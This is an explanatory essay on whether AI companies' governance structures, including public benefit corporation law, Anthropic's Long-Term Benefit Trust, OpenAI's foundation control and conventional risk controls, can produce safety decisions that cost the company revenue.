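# Can an AI company's governance structure produce costly safety decisions?

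## Who decides at an AI company, and what a costly safety choice is

An AI company's governance is the set of documents, bodies and votes that determines who makes its decisions and who can overrule them. The subject seemed obscure, as Time noted in *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, until OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in November 2023 and reinstated him five days later. Governance matters because AI companies must repeatedly decide whether a new model is safe enough to release, who may use it and how much longer to test it.

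Delaying a finished product for safety reasons costs a company revenue. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Executives with commitments that large will notice the revenue lost in each month of delay.

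### Shareholders, directors and the chief executive

Shareholders own a company but run very little of it. They vote on who sits on the board, on mergers, on changes to the charter (the company's founding document) and occasionally on a shareholder's proposal. The directors, who meet a handful of times a year, hire and can dismiss the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay and approve the company's largest commitments. The chief executive and staff decide nearly everything else, which at an AI company would normally include when to release a model.

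The main remedy for anyone above the chief executive who dislikes a decision is therefore to replace people. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard Law School told Wang and Binnie (2026), in *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows*, that the board usually decides whether to remove a chief executive, and a controlling shareholder relies on its power to replace the board. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, made a similar point about the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body of trustees without a financial stake that elects most of Anthropic's directors. The trust "cannot determine the everyday decisions" of directors or managers, he told the Associated Press in a report that Boston 25 News carried, so trustees who disagree have to go through the effort of removing directors. Removing directors is slow, while a company can release a model in a day.

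Voting power need not be proportional to investment, either. A share normally carries one vote, but founders of technology companies often keep a class of shares with ten votes each, which lets them sell much of the company and still choose its directors. Anthropic set up five classes of stock for its listing and offered the public one of them, as Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The seven founders cast 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters however many shares the public buys. Financial Express explained to small investors in *Anthropic IPO* that owning part of a company is different from controlling its decisions.

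Conventional governance, meaning a board that shareholders elect in proportion to their votes and no body with a public mission, leaves directors more exposed. Most large American companies now put every director up for election each year, which makes boards more responsive to investors. Stock exchanges add requirements of their own, such as an independent committee to nominate directors, but Nasdaq exempts any "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group controls the election of directors. Anthropic has used that exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

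### What directors owe, and why judges leave them alone

American corporate law places two main duties on directors. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves and deliberate before they decide. The duty of loyalty requires them to act in good faith for the company and its shareholders, not for themselves. A shareholder who thinks directors broke either duty can sue.

Shareholders who sue directors over an ordinary business decision seldom win. Under the business judgment rule, judges presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. Unless the shareholder rebuts that presumption, the court does not consider whether the decision was wise. The rule exists because judges do not run companies, they see a decision only after it has gone badly, and directors would stop taking risks if every failure could ruin them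 personally.

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), a shareholder of the Chicago Cubs sued because the club's president refused to install lights for night games, which every other major league team played. The shareholder alleged that the president cared more about the neighbourhood than about ticket sales. An Illinois appeals court rejected the suit because nobody had shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

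Courts' deference to directors generally protects an AI company's board whether it delays a model or releases it. A board that holds a model back for a quarter has little to fear from a court if it can connect the delay to the company's long-run interest, which is easy when a release could lead to lawsuits or lost customers. A board that releases the same model over its safety team's objections is usually about as safe from shareholder lawsuits. The law mostly doesn't force directors to maximise profit when they decide when to ship a product, though people sometimes claim it does. The pressure to ship comes from investors who can vote or sell, staff who hold shares, and rivals with a launch date.

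Judges scrutinize a board's decisions more closely when directors or controlling shareholders have a conflict of interest. A Tesla investor with nine shares won a case to cancel Elon Musk's 2018 pay package, though Musk got it back on appeal, as Mint recounted in *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*. Judges also do this when a company is for sale, as Twitter was when Musk bought it. Gadinis argues that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum, refusing him would have breached their duties, because he offered so much more than their advisers thought the company was worth. So a conventional board that is free to delay a product may still be unable to turn down a rich buyer whom it considers reckless. The public benefit corporation (PBC) exists partly to change that. It is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance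 shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

### When safety costs something

A costly safety choice is a decision to delay, restrict, withhold or spend for the sake of safety, made when the company expects to lose revenue, time or competitive position as a result. The definition depends on what the company expected when it decided, so executives who withhold a model believing they will lose a billion dollars have made a costly choice, even if customers later reward them.

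Much safety work falls outside the definition because customers pay for it. A bank that buys an AI system wants one that follows instructions and keeps the bank's data private. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that enterprises want models that people can easily control and understand, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). If he is right, a company that cared only about profit would also do much of this work, so outsiders can learn little about a company's governance from seeing it done. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

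Real cases are harder to classify than the definition suggests. The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* that Anthropic told investors its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even long-term ones, and gave examples. One was limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill in cybersecurity. This appears to fit the definition, since the company had a working product and withheld it from most buyers. Another was choosing not to build image and video generators, which Anthropic described as commercially attractive. The motive for that choice is less clear. Anthropic said it wanted the computing power for its research and safety priorities, but a company short of chips might also drop a side product for purely commercial reasons.

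Companies also have reasons to overstate or understate what they gave up for safety, since they may want the public to think them principled and investors to think them hard-headed. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety when addressing investors. A record of what the company gave up is better evidence than either kind of statement. It would show whether the product was finished, whether buyers were waiting, and whether a rival was already selling something similar.

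### What would make a structure reliable

A company that makes one costly safety choice has shown only that it could do so once, under the leader and market conditions it had then. A governance structure is reliable if it would probably produce the safe decision even under a different chief executive, a tighter market or angry investors. A company might withhold a dangerous model while it leads its rivals by six months, but release it if the lead were two weeks, if a more impatient executive were in charge, or if the share price halved and a large investor demanded new directors. Nobody can rerun history to test this, so the evidence has to come from times when a leader left or money ran short.

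A founder whom nobody can remove is protected from angry investors whether his choices are safe or reckless, so that protection doesn't guarantee safe ones. Nor do investors always push for recklessness. The Straits Times reported that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, after years of pushing back against shareholder activists who had tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings. Musk has acknowledged the risk of a founder who can't be removed, saying on an earnings call that he wanted more votes at Tesla, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy".

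### Permit, motivate, compel

Imagine a company with a finished model. Its testers find that it sometimes helps users break into computer networks, and they ask for three months to fix it. A rival will launch in four weeks. The finance department estimates that waiting would cost $2 billion.

If a company's structure permits the delay, its directors can vote either to delay or to launch on Monday without losing in court. The business judgment rule already gives an ordinary board about the same freedom, and public benefit corporation (PBC) status makes it more explicit.

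To motivate the delay, a structure must give the people deciding a reason of their own to prefer it. For example, the directors might be appointed by trustees who gain nothing from the $2 billion, or the executives might lose their bonuses if the model causes a serious incident. The people deciding can still launch the model, and they may do so if the sum is large enough.

Only someone who can stop the launch against the chief executive's wishes, such as a regulator or a committee with a veto, can compel the delay. The terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring come close to this. According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, OpenAI's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" on safety and security issues, and a committee of its nonprofit can halt a release. But a director who must ignore stockholders' financial interests may still think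 the model is safe enough to release, and the terms don't require the committee to act. If its members defer to the chief executive, the model is released on schedule. Their formal power, meaning what the documents allow them to do, would be large, but their effective power, meaning what they can do once staff, investors and partners respond, might be small.

### Who holds final control

The plainest measure of final control over a company is the power to choose most of its directors. At OpenAI, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation appoints the for-profit company's whole board, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Under the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), the nonprofit keeps this power only while it holds a special class of stock. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) still described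 the nonprofit as in control in December 2026. Anthropic splits control between the trust and the founders, on terms set out in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Google DeepMind has no public shareholders of its own and answers to its parent, Alphabet. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and the voting figure for Musk comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed just before its June listing.

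| Company | Who holds final control | Means of control | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Sole right to appoint the company's directors | EconoTimes, December 2026 |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust and the seven founders | The trust elects a majority of the board, with a condition on one seat; the founders cast 50.1% of the general vote | The Tech Portal, November 2026 |
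| Google DeepMind (Alphabet) | Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they vote together | Shares with extra votes, dating from before Google's listing | Mint, 2026, without current percentages |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Shares with extra votes, dating from before the 2012 listing | Wang and Binnie, April 2026, without current percentages |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | About 82% of SpaceX's votes | SpaceX, June 2026 |

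The condition in the Anthropic row applies to the seventh of seven board seats. The trust nominates that director, but a board committee that the founders will probably control must consent, Boston 25 News reported. At SpaceX, only holders of ten-vote shares can remove Musk from his posts, and he owns nearly all of those shares. SpaceX shareholders also have little recourse to the courts, because the company sends disputes to arbitration and uses a Texas law that blocks suits by anyone with less than 3% of the stock.

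There are four main views on what would make an AI company choose safety at a real cost. The first is that directors who answer only to investors will eventually choose money over safety, so someone without a financial stake must have power over the board. The second is that a conventional board can make the same hard decisions, with clearer lines of responsibility, if it has the recommended controls, such as independent directors, a risk committee, outside audits and protected channels for staff to raise concerns. The third is that governance documents only give people options, and the outcome depends on whether those in charge have the courage to use them. The fourth is that a company that holds back alone will lose its market to a less careful rival, so only rules that bind every competitor can make companies reliably choose safety.

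## The case that an unusual structure is needed

When Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it argued that people with no financial stake in an AI company should choose its directors. It reasoned that AI can badly harm people who have no dealings with the company that builds it, and that directors of an ordinary company have little reason to consider that harm because they answer only to shareholders. Public benefit corporation (PBC) status allows directors to consider it, but nobody outside the company can make them do so.

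*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives a longer legal account of the trust's design and the company's motives. The three lawyers drafted the trust as outside counsel to Anthropic, so they, like Anthropic, were describing their own work.

### Harm to people outside the deal

An externality is a cost or benefit that a transaction brings to someone who never agreed to it. Anthropic's examples were factory pollution, the risk that banks pose to the financial system, and the dangers that weapons manufacturers create for national security. Customers, workers and suppliers can demand better terms from a company or refuse to deal with it, but a family living downwind of its factory can't. Anthropic expected AI to create "unprecedentedly large externalities", including threats to humanity, and argued that ordinary governance serves the public less well as externalities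 grow.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion can earn $20 billion by releasing a model now, and its staff put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, with damage of $10 trillion. Shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth, so their expected loss is 1% of $1.5 trillion, or $15 billion. On average the release leaves them $5 billion better off. The expected damage to everyone is $100 billion, five times what the release earns. Directors who did the sums correctly and served only the shareholders would release the model. (Real shareholders would be less keen than this, since most of them own other companies and all of them live somewhere that the catastrophe might reach.)

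The usual remedy for an externality is a law, such as a pollution tax or a safety standard. Anthropic argued that it needed a special structure because it thought AI was moving too fast for the laws and social norms that restrain other dangerous industries. It didn't claim that AI was otherwise an exception. If governments catch up, a special structure will matter less.

Anthropic also said that public benefit and commercial success rarely conflict from day to day, and that it needed the trust for "extreme events". Morley and colleagues likewise reported that the founders believed safety and profit go together. If that were always true, an ordinary profit-seeking board would do just as well, so the case for the trust depends entirely on the exceptions. That case is also hard to test, since years might pass without an exception.

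### Whom directors answer to

Only shareholders can elect, remove or sue the directors of an ordinary company, and companies often pay directors partly in shares. In Anthropic's view, these arrangements push directors towards shareholders' financial interests.

The main objection is that ordinary boards can already prioritize safety. The business judgment rule protects their decisions, and a conventional board may consider outsiders' interests to the extent that this benefits its shareholders financially, according to Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026). That condition is usually easy to meet, since an accident with a model would generally hurt the company too.

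Anthropic acknowledged a "rich debate" over how far directors may serve people other than shareholders, but took no side because its argument didn't depend on the answer. Even if directors are free to delay a model, they are still elected by shareholders who would lose money from the delay, and they may own shares themselves. The objection that directors already have this freedom refutes the claim that the law forbids ordinary boards to choose safety, but Anthropic hadn't made that claim. The objection is weaker against the claim that such boards will tend not to choose safety.

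The strength of that tendency is an open empirical question, and neither Anthropic nor its lawyers offered evidence on it. Anthropic called the trust an experiment and its design a "considered hypothesis", and said it wasn't ready to recommend the arrangement to others.

### What Delaware's public benefit law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI are both Delaware PBCs, a form that the state created in 2013. The current statute, Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, requires the board to run the company "in a manner that balances" three interests:

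- the financial interests of the stockholders;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
- the specific public benefit that the company has named in its charter.

CNA's *What is a public benefit corporation, the Anthropic legal structure?* (2026) reported that Anthropic's charter names the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long term benefit of humanity". The statute doesn't rank or weight the three interests. Anthropic warned investors that its board might not resolve a conflict in their favour, but the board could also favour them in nearly every conflict and still say that it had balanced the three interests. OpenAI's charter removes that freedom on safety and security questions.

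The statute also gives directors broad protection. Under section 365(b), a director who makes a decision involving this balance has satisfied all duties to the company and its stockholders if the director was informed and disinterested and the decision is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". That last condition excludes almost nothing, because a Delaware judge has read it as a ban on waste, which Gibson Dunn described as a deal in which the company gets nothing in return.

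"Disinterested" is also weaker than it sounds. Under section 365(c), owning the company's stock doesn't by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would at an ordinary company. Each of Anthropic's seven founders expected to keep stock worth more than $18 billion at the top of the preliminary price range, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The law would therefore generally treat a founder on the board as disinterested even when voting on a delay that would reduce the value of that stock.

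A director who fails to balance interests at all faces little personal risk. Many companies' charters excuse directors from paying damages unless they acted disloyally or in bad faith. Under the Delaware Code, if the director has no conflict of interest, failing to balance counts as neither disloyalty nor bad faith for this purpose, unless the charter says otherwise.

At least every two years, the company must send its stockholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring progress, and it assesses the results. The company does not have to publish the statement or hire an outsider to check it, though its charter or bylaws can require both.

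Sarah Kreps of Cornell's Tech Policy Institute doubts that AI companies can judge their own benefit to the public. She told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Boston 25 News, that Silicon Valley has "echo chambers" of people who really think their work is good for humanity, and that someone immersed in that world might not even ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit. Her concern is a serious one for Anthropic, whose stated purpose is the long-term benefit of humanity. A company could cite that purpose to justify withholding a powerful model, or releasing it quickly so that researchers can cure diseases with it, and no agreed measure would show which choice was better.

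Supporters of a trust can use some of this to argue for one. If nobody can write the purpose precisely enough for a court to enforce, someone has to exercise judgment, and who that is matters a great deal. But trustees have to interpret the same vague purpose, and they may have spent their careers among people who interpret it the way the company does.

### Who can sue, and with how many shares

Members of the public can't sue a PBC's directors for neglecting them. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to people because of their interest in the public benefit or because the company's conduct affects them. If criminals used an AI model to shut down a hospital, the patients might have a claim against the company under some other law, but they couldn't ask a court to enforce the balancing requirement. Neither could the company's customers or staff, unless they held shares.

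Delaware Code lets stockholders sue to enforce the balance if they own at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a company listed on a national exchange, a stake worth $2 million on the day the suit is filed is enough if that is less than 2%. Several investors can combine their holdings to reach the minimum. Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019), an earlier version, applied the same thresholds only to derivative suits, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf. The current text applies them to any suit to enforce the balance.

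Anthropic sold its shares to the public at $83 each, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Prices Class A Common Stock IPO at 83 Dollars Per Share* (2026). At that price, an investor needed 24,097 shares to reach the $2,000,000 required to sue. When trading opened at $111.50, 17,938 shares were enough.

The 2% test would have been far harder to meet. Business Today put the company's value at $1.26 trillion at $70 a share, counting all shares, which implies about 18 billion of them. Two per cent of that is 360 million shares, worth about $30 billion at the offer price. (The true figure would be somewhat lower, because the 18 billion probably includes shares that the company hasn't yet issued.)

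A hundred people with $20,000 each could therefore sue Anthropic's directors, and so could a charity that cared about AI safety and had $2 million to invest. But a separate Delaware rule requires anyone suing on the company's behalf to have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so the charity would have to invest beforehand.

An investor angry about a delay can use the same right to sue. The investor could argue that the board gave too little weight to stockholders' financial interests, just as the charity could argue that the board gave too little weight to the public. Complaints about financial interests seem likelier, because most people with $2 million of Anthropic stock bought it hoping to make money. Either plaintiff would have to overcome the directors' protection under section 365(b), and the first investors who tried to do so in court failed.

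### When a buyer offers a very high price

PBC status changes a board's legal position most when someone wants to buy the company. Under the doctrine from the 1986 *Revlon* case, directors who sell control of an ordinary Delaware company must seek the best value reasonably available for stockholders. Selling an AI company could affect safety more than any single release, because the buyer would get the models and make every later decision about them.

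Stavros Gadinis argued in a Boston 25 News report that Twitter's directors couldn't lawfully have refused Elon Musk's very high bid in 2022, even if they distrusted him. An AI company's directors would face the same problem if they received such a bid from a buyer who planned to strip the safeguards from its models.

Gadinis may overstate how far the law compels a sale. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026) describes the duty to seek the best value as arising when directors sell control, which leaves some room for a board that doesn't want to sell to anyone. Twitter's directors would still have had trouble defending a refusal, because they would have needed a reason connected to stockholders' financial interests, and their own advisers had just told them the offer was generous.

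How the doctrine applied to PBCs was unclear until July 2026, when the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026). The case concerned MPower Financing, which lends to international students in the United States. According to Gibson Dunn, MPower was about to fall below the minimum cash balance its lenders required. Two funds that already held its debt and some of its stock offered new financing, on condition that they could also convert about $109 million of debt into shares at $2.25 each. Investors had paid $15.50 a share in 2021. Full conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to about 85%.

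Owners of more than half the stock demanded a vote on the deal, and both the chief executive and the company's lawyers recommended one. A committee of three independent directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote. Stockholders with roughly 30% of the company sued, and the judge dismissed the case before trial.

The judge held that directors who must by law balance three interests can't also have a duty to maximise one of them. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties* (2026) reports that some lawyers were already calling PBC status a "sweet pill" because it might let a board reject a higher bid from a buyer who wouldn't support the mission. The ruling strengthens their position. On this reading, a PBC board that faced Gadinis's version of Musk could refuse him and give its real reason.

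The ruling doesn't mean that a PBC board will protect its mission. MPower's directors gave control of a mission-driven company to its lenders, and the PBC statute protected them from the stockholders who objected. The judge never decided whether the directors had properly considered students or the company's purpose. The stockholders' complaint challenged only the search for better financial terms, and their argument that the directors had failed to balance competing interests came too late and lacked specific facts. Gibson Dunn cautioned that a better-prepared complaint might succeed, that a higher court could disagree, and that judges may still decide to examine whether a PBC board's balancing was reasonable.

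### Directors chosen by people with no money at stake

Anthropic concluded that PBC status alone wasn't enough, because it legally allowed directors to consider the public but didn't make them answerable to the public or change their incentives. So Anthropic created the trust, which it called "a different kind of stockholder".

Trustees influence safety decisions indirectly. They choose directors, who know that they could lose their seats if they neglect the mission and that the trustees gain nothing from an early launch. The directors can give managers similar incentives through how they choose and pay the chief executive. Anthropic said, for example, that the trust could ensure that its leaders had an incentive to evaluate future models carefully for catastrophic risks, when they might otherwise prioritize getting to market.

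Critics can ask who holds the trustees to account. Anthropic's board picked the original five, and Morley and colleagues explained that serving trustees choose their successors, much as the directors of a nonprofit hospital do. The trust serves a purpose and has no named beneficiaries. It is meant to benefit humanity, but the public has no vote, and the people whom AI might harm can't remove a trustee who ignores them.

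The trust's designers included checks on the trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms, and they must consult the company's directors and chief executive before appointing a new trustee. The company can go to court to enforce the trust, and so can groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. But all of these checks give power to the trustees' colleagues, the company or its investors. They might stop trustees from becoming eccentric or lazy, but they do nothing for outsiders.

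Other critics have the opposite worry, that the trust is too weak. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay that predates the company's listing, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic hadn't shown that the trustees could do anything stockholders disliked. It is hard to address both complaints, because giving investors more power to correct bad trustees also gives them more power to remove good ones. Anthropic described this as one of the hardest problems in the design, and chose to have the required stockholder majority rise as the trust gained power.

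Having no financial interest removes only one source of bias. The first five trustees included the founder of an AI safety research group and the interim head of Effective Ventures, a charity with close ties to the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in AI risk. Kreps's worry about echo chambers could apply to them. Two others ran global health and development organisations, which have little to do with Silicon Valley, but these trustees may have needed more help to judge a technical dispute about a model.

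### Agreeing the terms before the money arrives

Founders have the most freedom to adopt such a structure before they need much money. Anthropic included an early version of the trust in its first major investment agreement in 2021, and set up the present one when it closed its third large funding round. Investors from that round onwards received the right to elect a director. Everyone who bought shares afterwards knew that the trust would eventually choose a majority of the board, and anyone who objected could offer less or decline to invest.

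Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested that PBC status could lead some investors to discount the stock. Anthropic nevertheless sold its shares above its preliminary range of $70 to $78. An ordinary company with the same business might have sold its shares for even more, but the structure didn't deter the buyers Anthropic needed.

DeepMind's founders tried to win independence after selling their London AI laboratory to Google in 2014. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating for an independent legal structure, and had considered a form that nonprofits use. They reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build. Google ended the talks that spring.

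Google already owned DeepMind and paid for its research, so by granting independence it would have given up control of a valuable laboratory and gained very little. The founders could only ask for independence or leave. Before the sale, they could have refused to sell without a binding agreement, though Google might then have refused to buy. The failed negotiation is good evidence about bargaining power, but it doesn't show whether an independent DeepMind would have made safer decisions.

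Investors sometimes accept a public mission after they have put their money in. Veeva Systems, a software company, went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and became a public benefit corporation (PBC) in 2021, as Boston 25 News noted. But PBC status alone doesn't take away stockholders' votes or their right to choose the board, so Veeva's investors gave up much less than Google would have by letting DeepMind go.

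xAI, Musk's AI company, had a public mission from the start and dropped it about a year later. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation in Nevada, with the stated aim of having "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's rules looked tougher than Delaware's in one respect. According to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*, the company had to have an outsider assess its compliance every year and publish a report. In May 2024 xAI gave up the status without announcing it, as state records showed and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* later reported. Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI at the time.

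Adopting a mission early therefore isn't enough if the owners can later remove it. Delaware once made removal harder by requiring approval from the holders of two-thirds of a PBC's stock for certain changes (Delaware Code, 2019). The state abolished this requirement in 2020, according to Gibson Dunn, which made it easier for ordinary companies to become PBCs and to convert back. A founder who wants the mission to survive a later change of mind now has to write a stricter requirement into the company's own documents, or give someone else the power to block the removal.

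## The case that good conventional governance is enough

Most companies that could do serious harm, including airlines and banks, have neither a trust nor a charter that states a public mission. They rely on a board elected by shareholders and on controls for reporting bad news to the board and checking that managers follow their own rules. The case for running an AI company this way starts from the belief that when boards approve dangerous products, it is usually because directors don't know about the danger or learn of it too late. If that is right, better information would improve safety more than a different owner would.

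The controls also have practical advantages over a trust. Thousands of companies use them, so an AI company can hire people who have run them elsewhere. Investors don't have to guess what an unfamiliar body might do to their shares, and judges can draw on decades of cases about what directors must do. When shareholders elect a single board, that board is clearly responsible for a bad release, whereas Anthropic's founders, trustees and directors would share the responsibility.

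Shareholders would also lose heavily in a catastrophe. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, its developer could expect lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a forced withdrawal of the product. A board that cared only about the share price would still want to prevent this, if it heard about the danger in time.

### What each control does before a risky release

The imaginary company described earlier has a finished model that sometimes helps users break into computer networks. Its testers want three months to fix it, a rival will launch in four weeks, and waiting would cost $2 billion. If the company had no controls, the chief executive could launch on Monday and tell the board at its next meeting.

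Independent directors are board members who don't work for the company or do significant business with it, so none of them would lose a bonus over a three-month delay. They can meet without the chief executive, ask why the testers object and vote to postpone the launch. But they work part-time, and whoever controls the shareholder vote can replace them, as a single founder can at Meta and SpaceX.

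A board risk committee is a small group of directors who examine the company's largest dangers. The full board might give a launch ten minutes between reviewing the accounts and discussing an acquisition, while the committee can spend an afternoon questioning the testers without the product team present. The committee can only recommend a delay unless the board also gives it the power to block a release.

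The risk officer is a senior executive who runs risk assessment across the company and has no sales target. This officer would write the assessment for the committee, including the testers' request for three months. The officer needs direct access to the board and some protection from dismissal, because an officer whom the chief executive can fire at will may be tempted to call the problem manageable.

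Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company's safeguards work, and they report to the board. They would find out whether the testers had examined the version of a model that customers would get, whether anyone had cut the tests short to meet the launch date, and whether the summary that reached the board matched the results. They wouldn't normally decide whether the model was too dangerous to release.

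Outside auditors can test the model or check whether the company followed its own procedures. The chief executive can't fire them, though the company may decide not to hire them again.

Protected reporting channels let staff take a concern to a director or a regulator without risking their jobs. They matter most when the other controls have failed. If a manager removed the hacking results from the report, a tester could tell the risk committee directly. The tester would be more likely to do so if they had not signed an agreement never to criticise the company.

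With all six controls in place, a chief executive could hardly launch on Monday without the board knowing. To launch anyway, the chief executive would have to persuade or overrule people who had objected in writing.

### The three lines of defence

Many companies organise risk management using the "three lines of defence" model, which *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts to AI companies. Under this model, someone is responsible for each part of risk management, and different people check the work.

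The first line is the people who build the product. At an AI company, these are the research leads and product managers, who must find and reduce the risks in their own models. An executive such as the chief technology officer is ultimately responsible. Schuett advises against splitting this responsibility among several executives, since each might then leave a problem to the others.

The second line helps and challenges the first. It includes the risk management, legal and compliance teams, with a chief risk officer accountable for the whole process. In the example, the second line might ask whether three months is long enough, or whether the company could release the model safely to a few vetted customers. Schuett thought companies should generally not give this job to their existing AI safety or ethics teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

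Internal audit, the third line, assesses the work of the other two and reports to the board. Schuett argues that directors need it as "an independent ally in the company" because they work part-time and depend on executives for information about those same executives. He would add outside auditors but not replace internal audit with them, because outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive research, and their audits usually describe a single moment.

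Schuett also reports the model's weaknesses. First-line staff have often earned more by making profits than by reducing risks. The second line may lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. People in every line may assume that someone else will catch the problem.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence he found concerned only internal audit, and some of it was thin. For example, in one survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The model also failed to prevent past scandals and financial crises, though Schuett counts this as only weak evidence against it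 because the companies may have applied it badly.

Defenders of conventional governance can point to long experience with these controls, but they can't claim proof that the controls work. Anthropic called its trust a hypothesis, and conventional governance is to some extent a hypothesis too, though many more companies have tried it.

### What experts recommended in 2023

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of experts on what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. AGI here means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Of the 92 people invited from AI companies, universities and civil society, 51 replied. They rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39 overall and positive for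 every statement.

The experts supported the governance controls, but they supported testing the models directly more strongly. Average support was 1.4 for both board risk committees and chief risk officers, 1.3 for both internal audit teams and outside audits of a company's governance, and 1.9 for both risk assessments before release and tests for dangerous capabilities. Schuett and colleagues found no public evidence that any of the AI companies had a board risk committee, a chief risk officer or an internal audit team.

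About a quarter of respondents answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management, the ordinary business term for managing risk across a whole company. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many hadn't heard of it. This gives the conventional view some support, because it suggests that specialists in AI safety had paid little attention to what other industries already did.

The survey is much weaker evidence on whether the controls work. The researchers chose people they regarded as leading experts, didn't ask them for reasons, and thought the abstract wording had probably made agreement easier. Respondents also gave up nothing by agreeing that a company should have a risk committee. Pausing development when a company detects dangerous capabilities would be more expensive, and company staff, who would have to carry it out, supported it a little less than other respondents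 did (an average of 1.4, compared with 1.9). With so few respondents, the difference could be chance.

### What companies have put in writing

By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks, the policies that set out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or halts. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, if the framework met the highest possible standard.

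Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for governance alone was 20%. Anthropic scored 49% on governance and OpenAI 35%, well ahead of xAI (16%), Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (12%). The scores for individual controls show that most companies had promised little.

| Control | Highest scores | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Executive risk officer | Anthropic, 75% | Eight of the twelve scored 0% |
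| Board risk committee | OpenAI and Naver, 90% | Anthropic scored 25%, and nine companies scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | Microsoft, 50% | Seven scored 0%, including OpenAI and Meta |
| Outside audit | G42, 90%; Anthropic, 75% | OpenAI scored 50%; Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI scored 10% |
| Protected reporting | Anthropic and G42, 90% | Microsoft and xAI scored 75%, OpenAI 25% |

Even the high scores often came with limits. Anthropic promised an outside review about once a year, but only of "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could confirm that the company had written the required report on a model without judging whether the report was right. Stelling and colleagues couldn't tell whether Anthropic's risk officer was supposed to make decisions or to challenge them.

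A company that adopted the best provision any company had on each governance item would have scored 75%. The gap between this composite score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggested that companies may still need to invent ways of measuring AI risk, but could borrow existing governance practices. That supports the case for conventional governance, because it means AI companies could improve a lot without changing who owns them.

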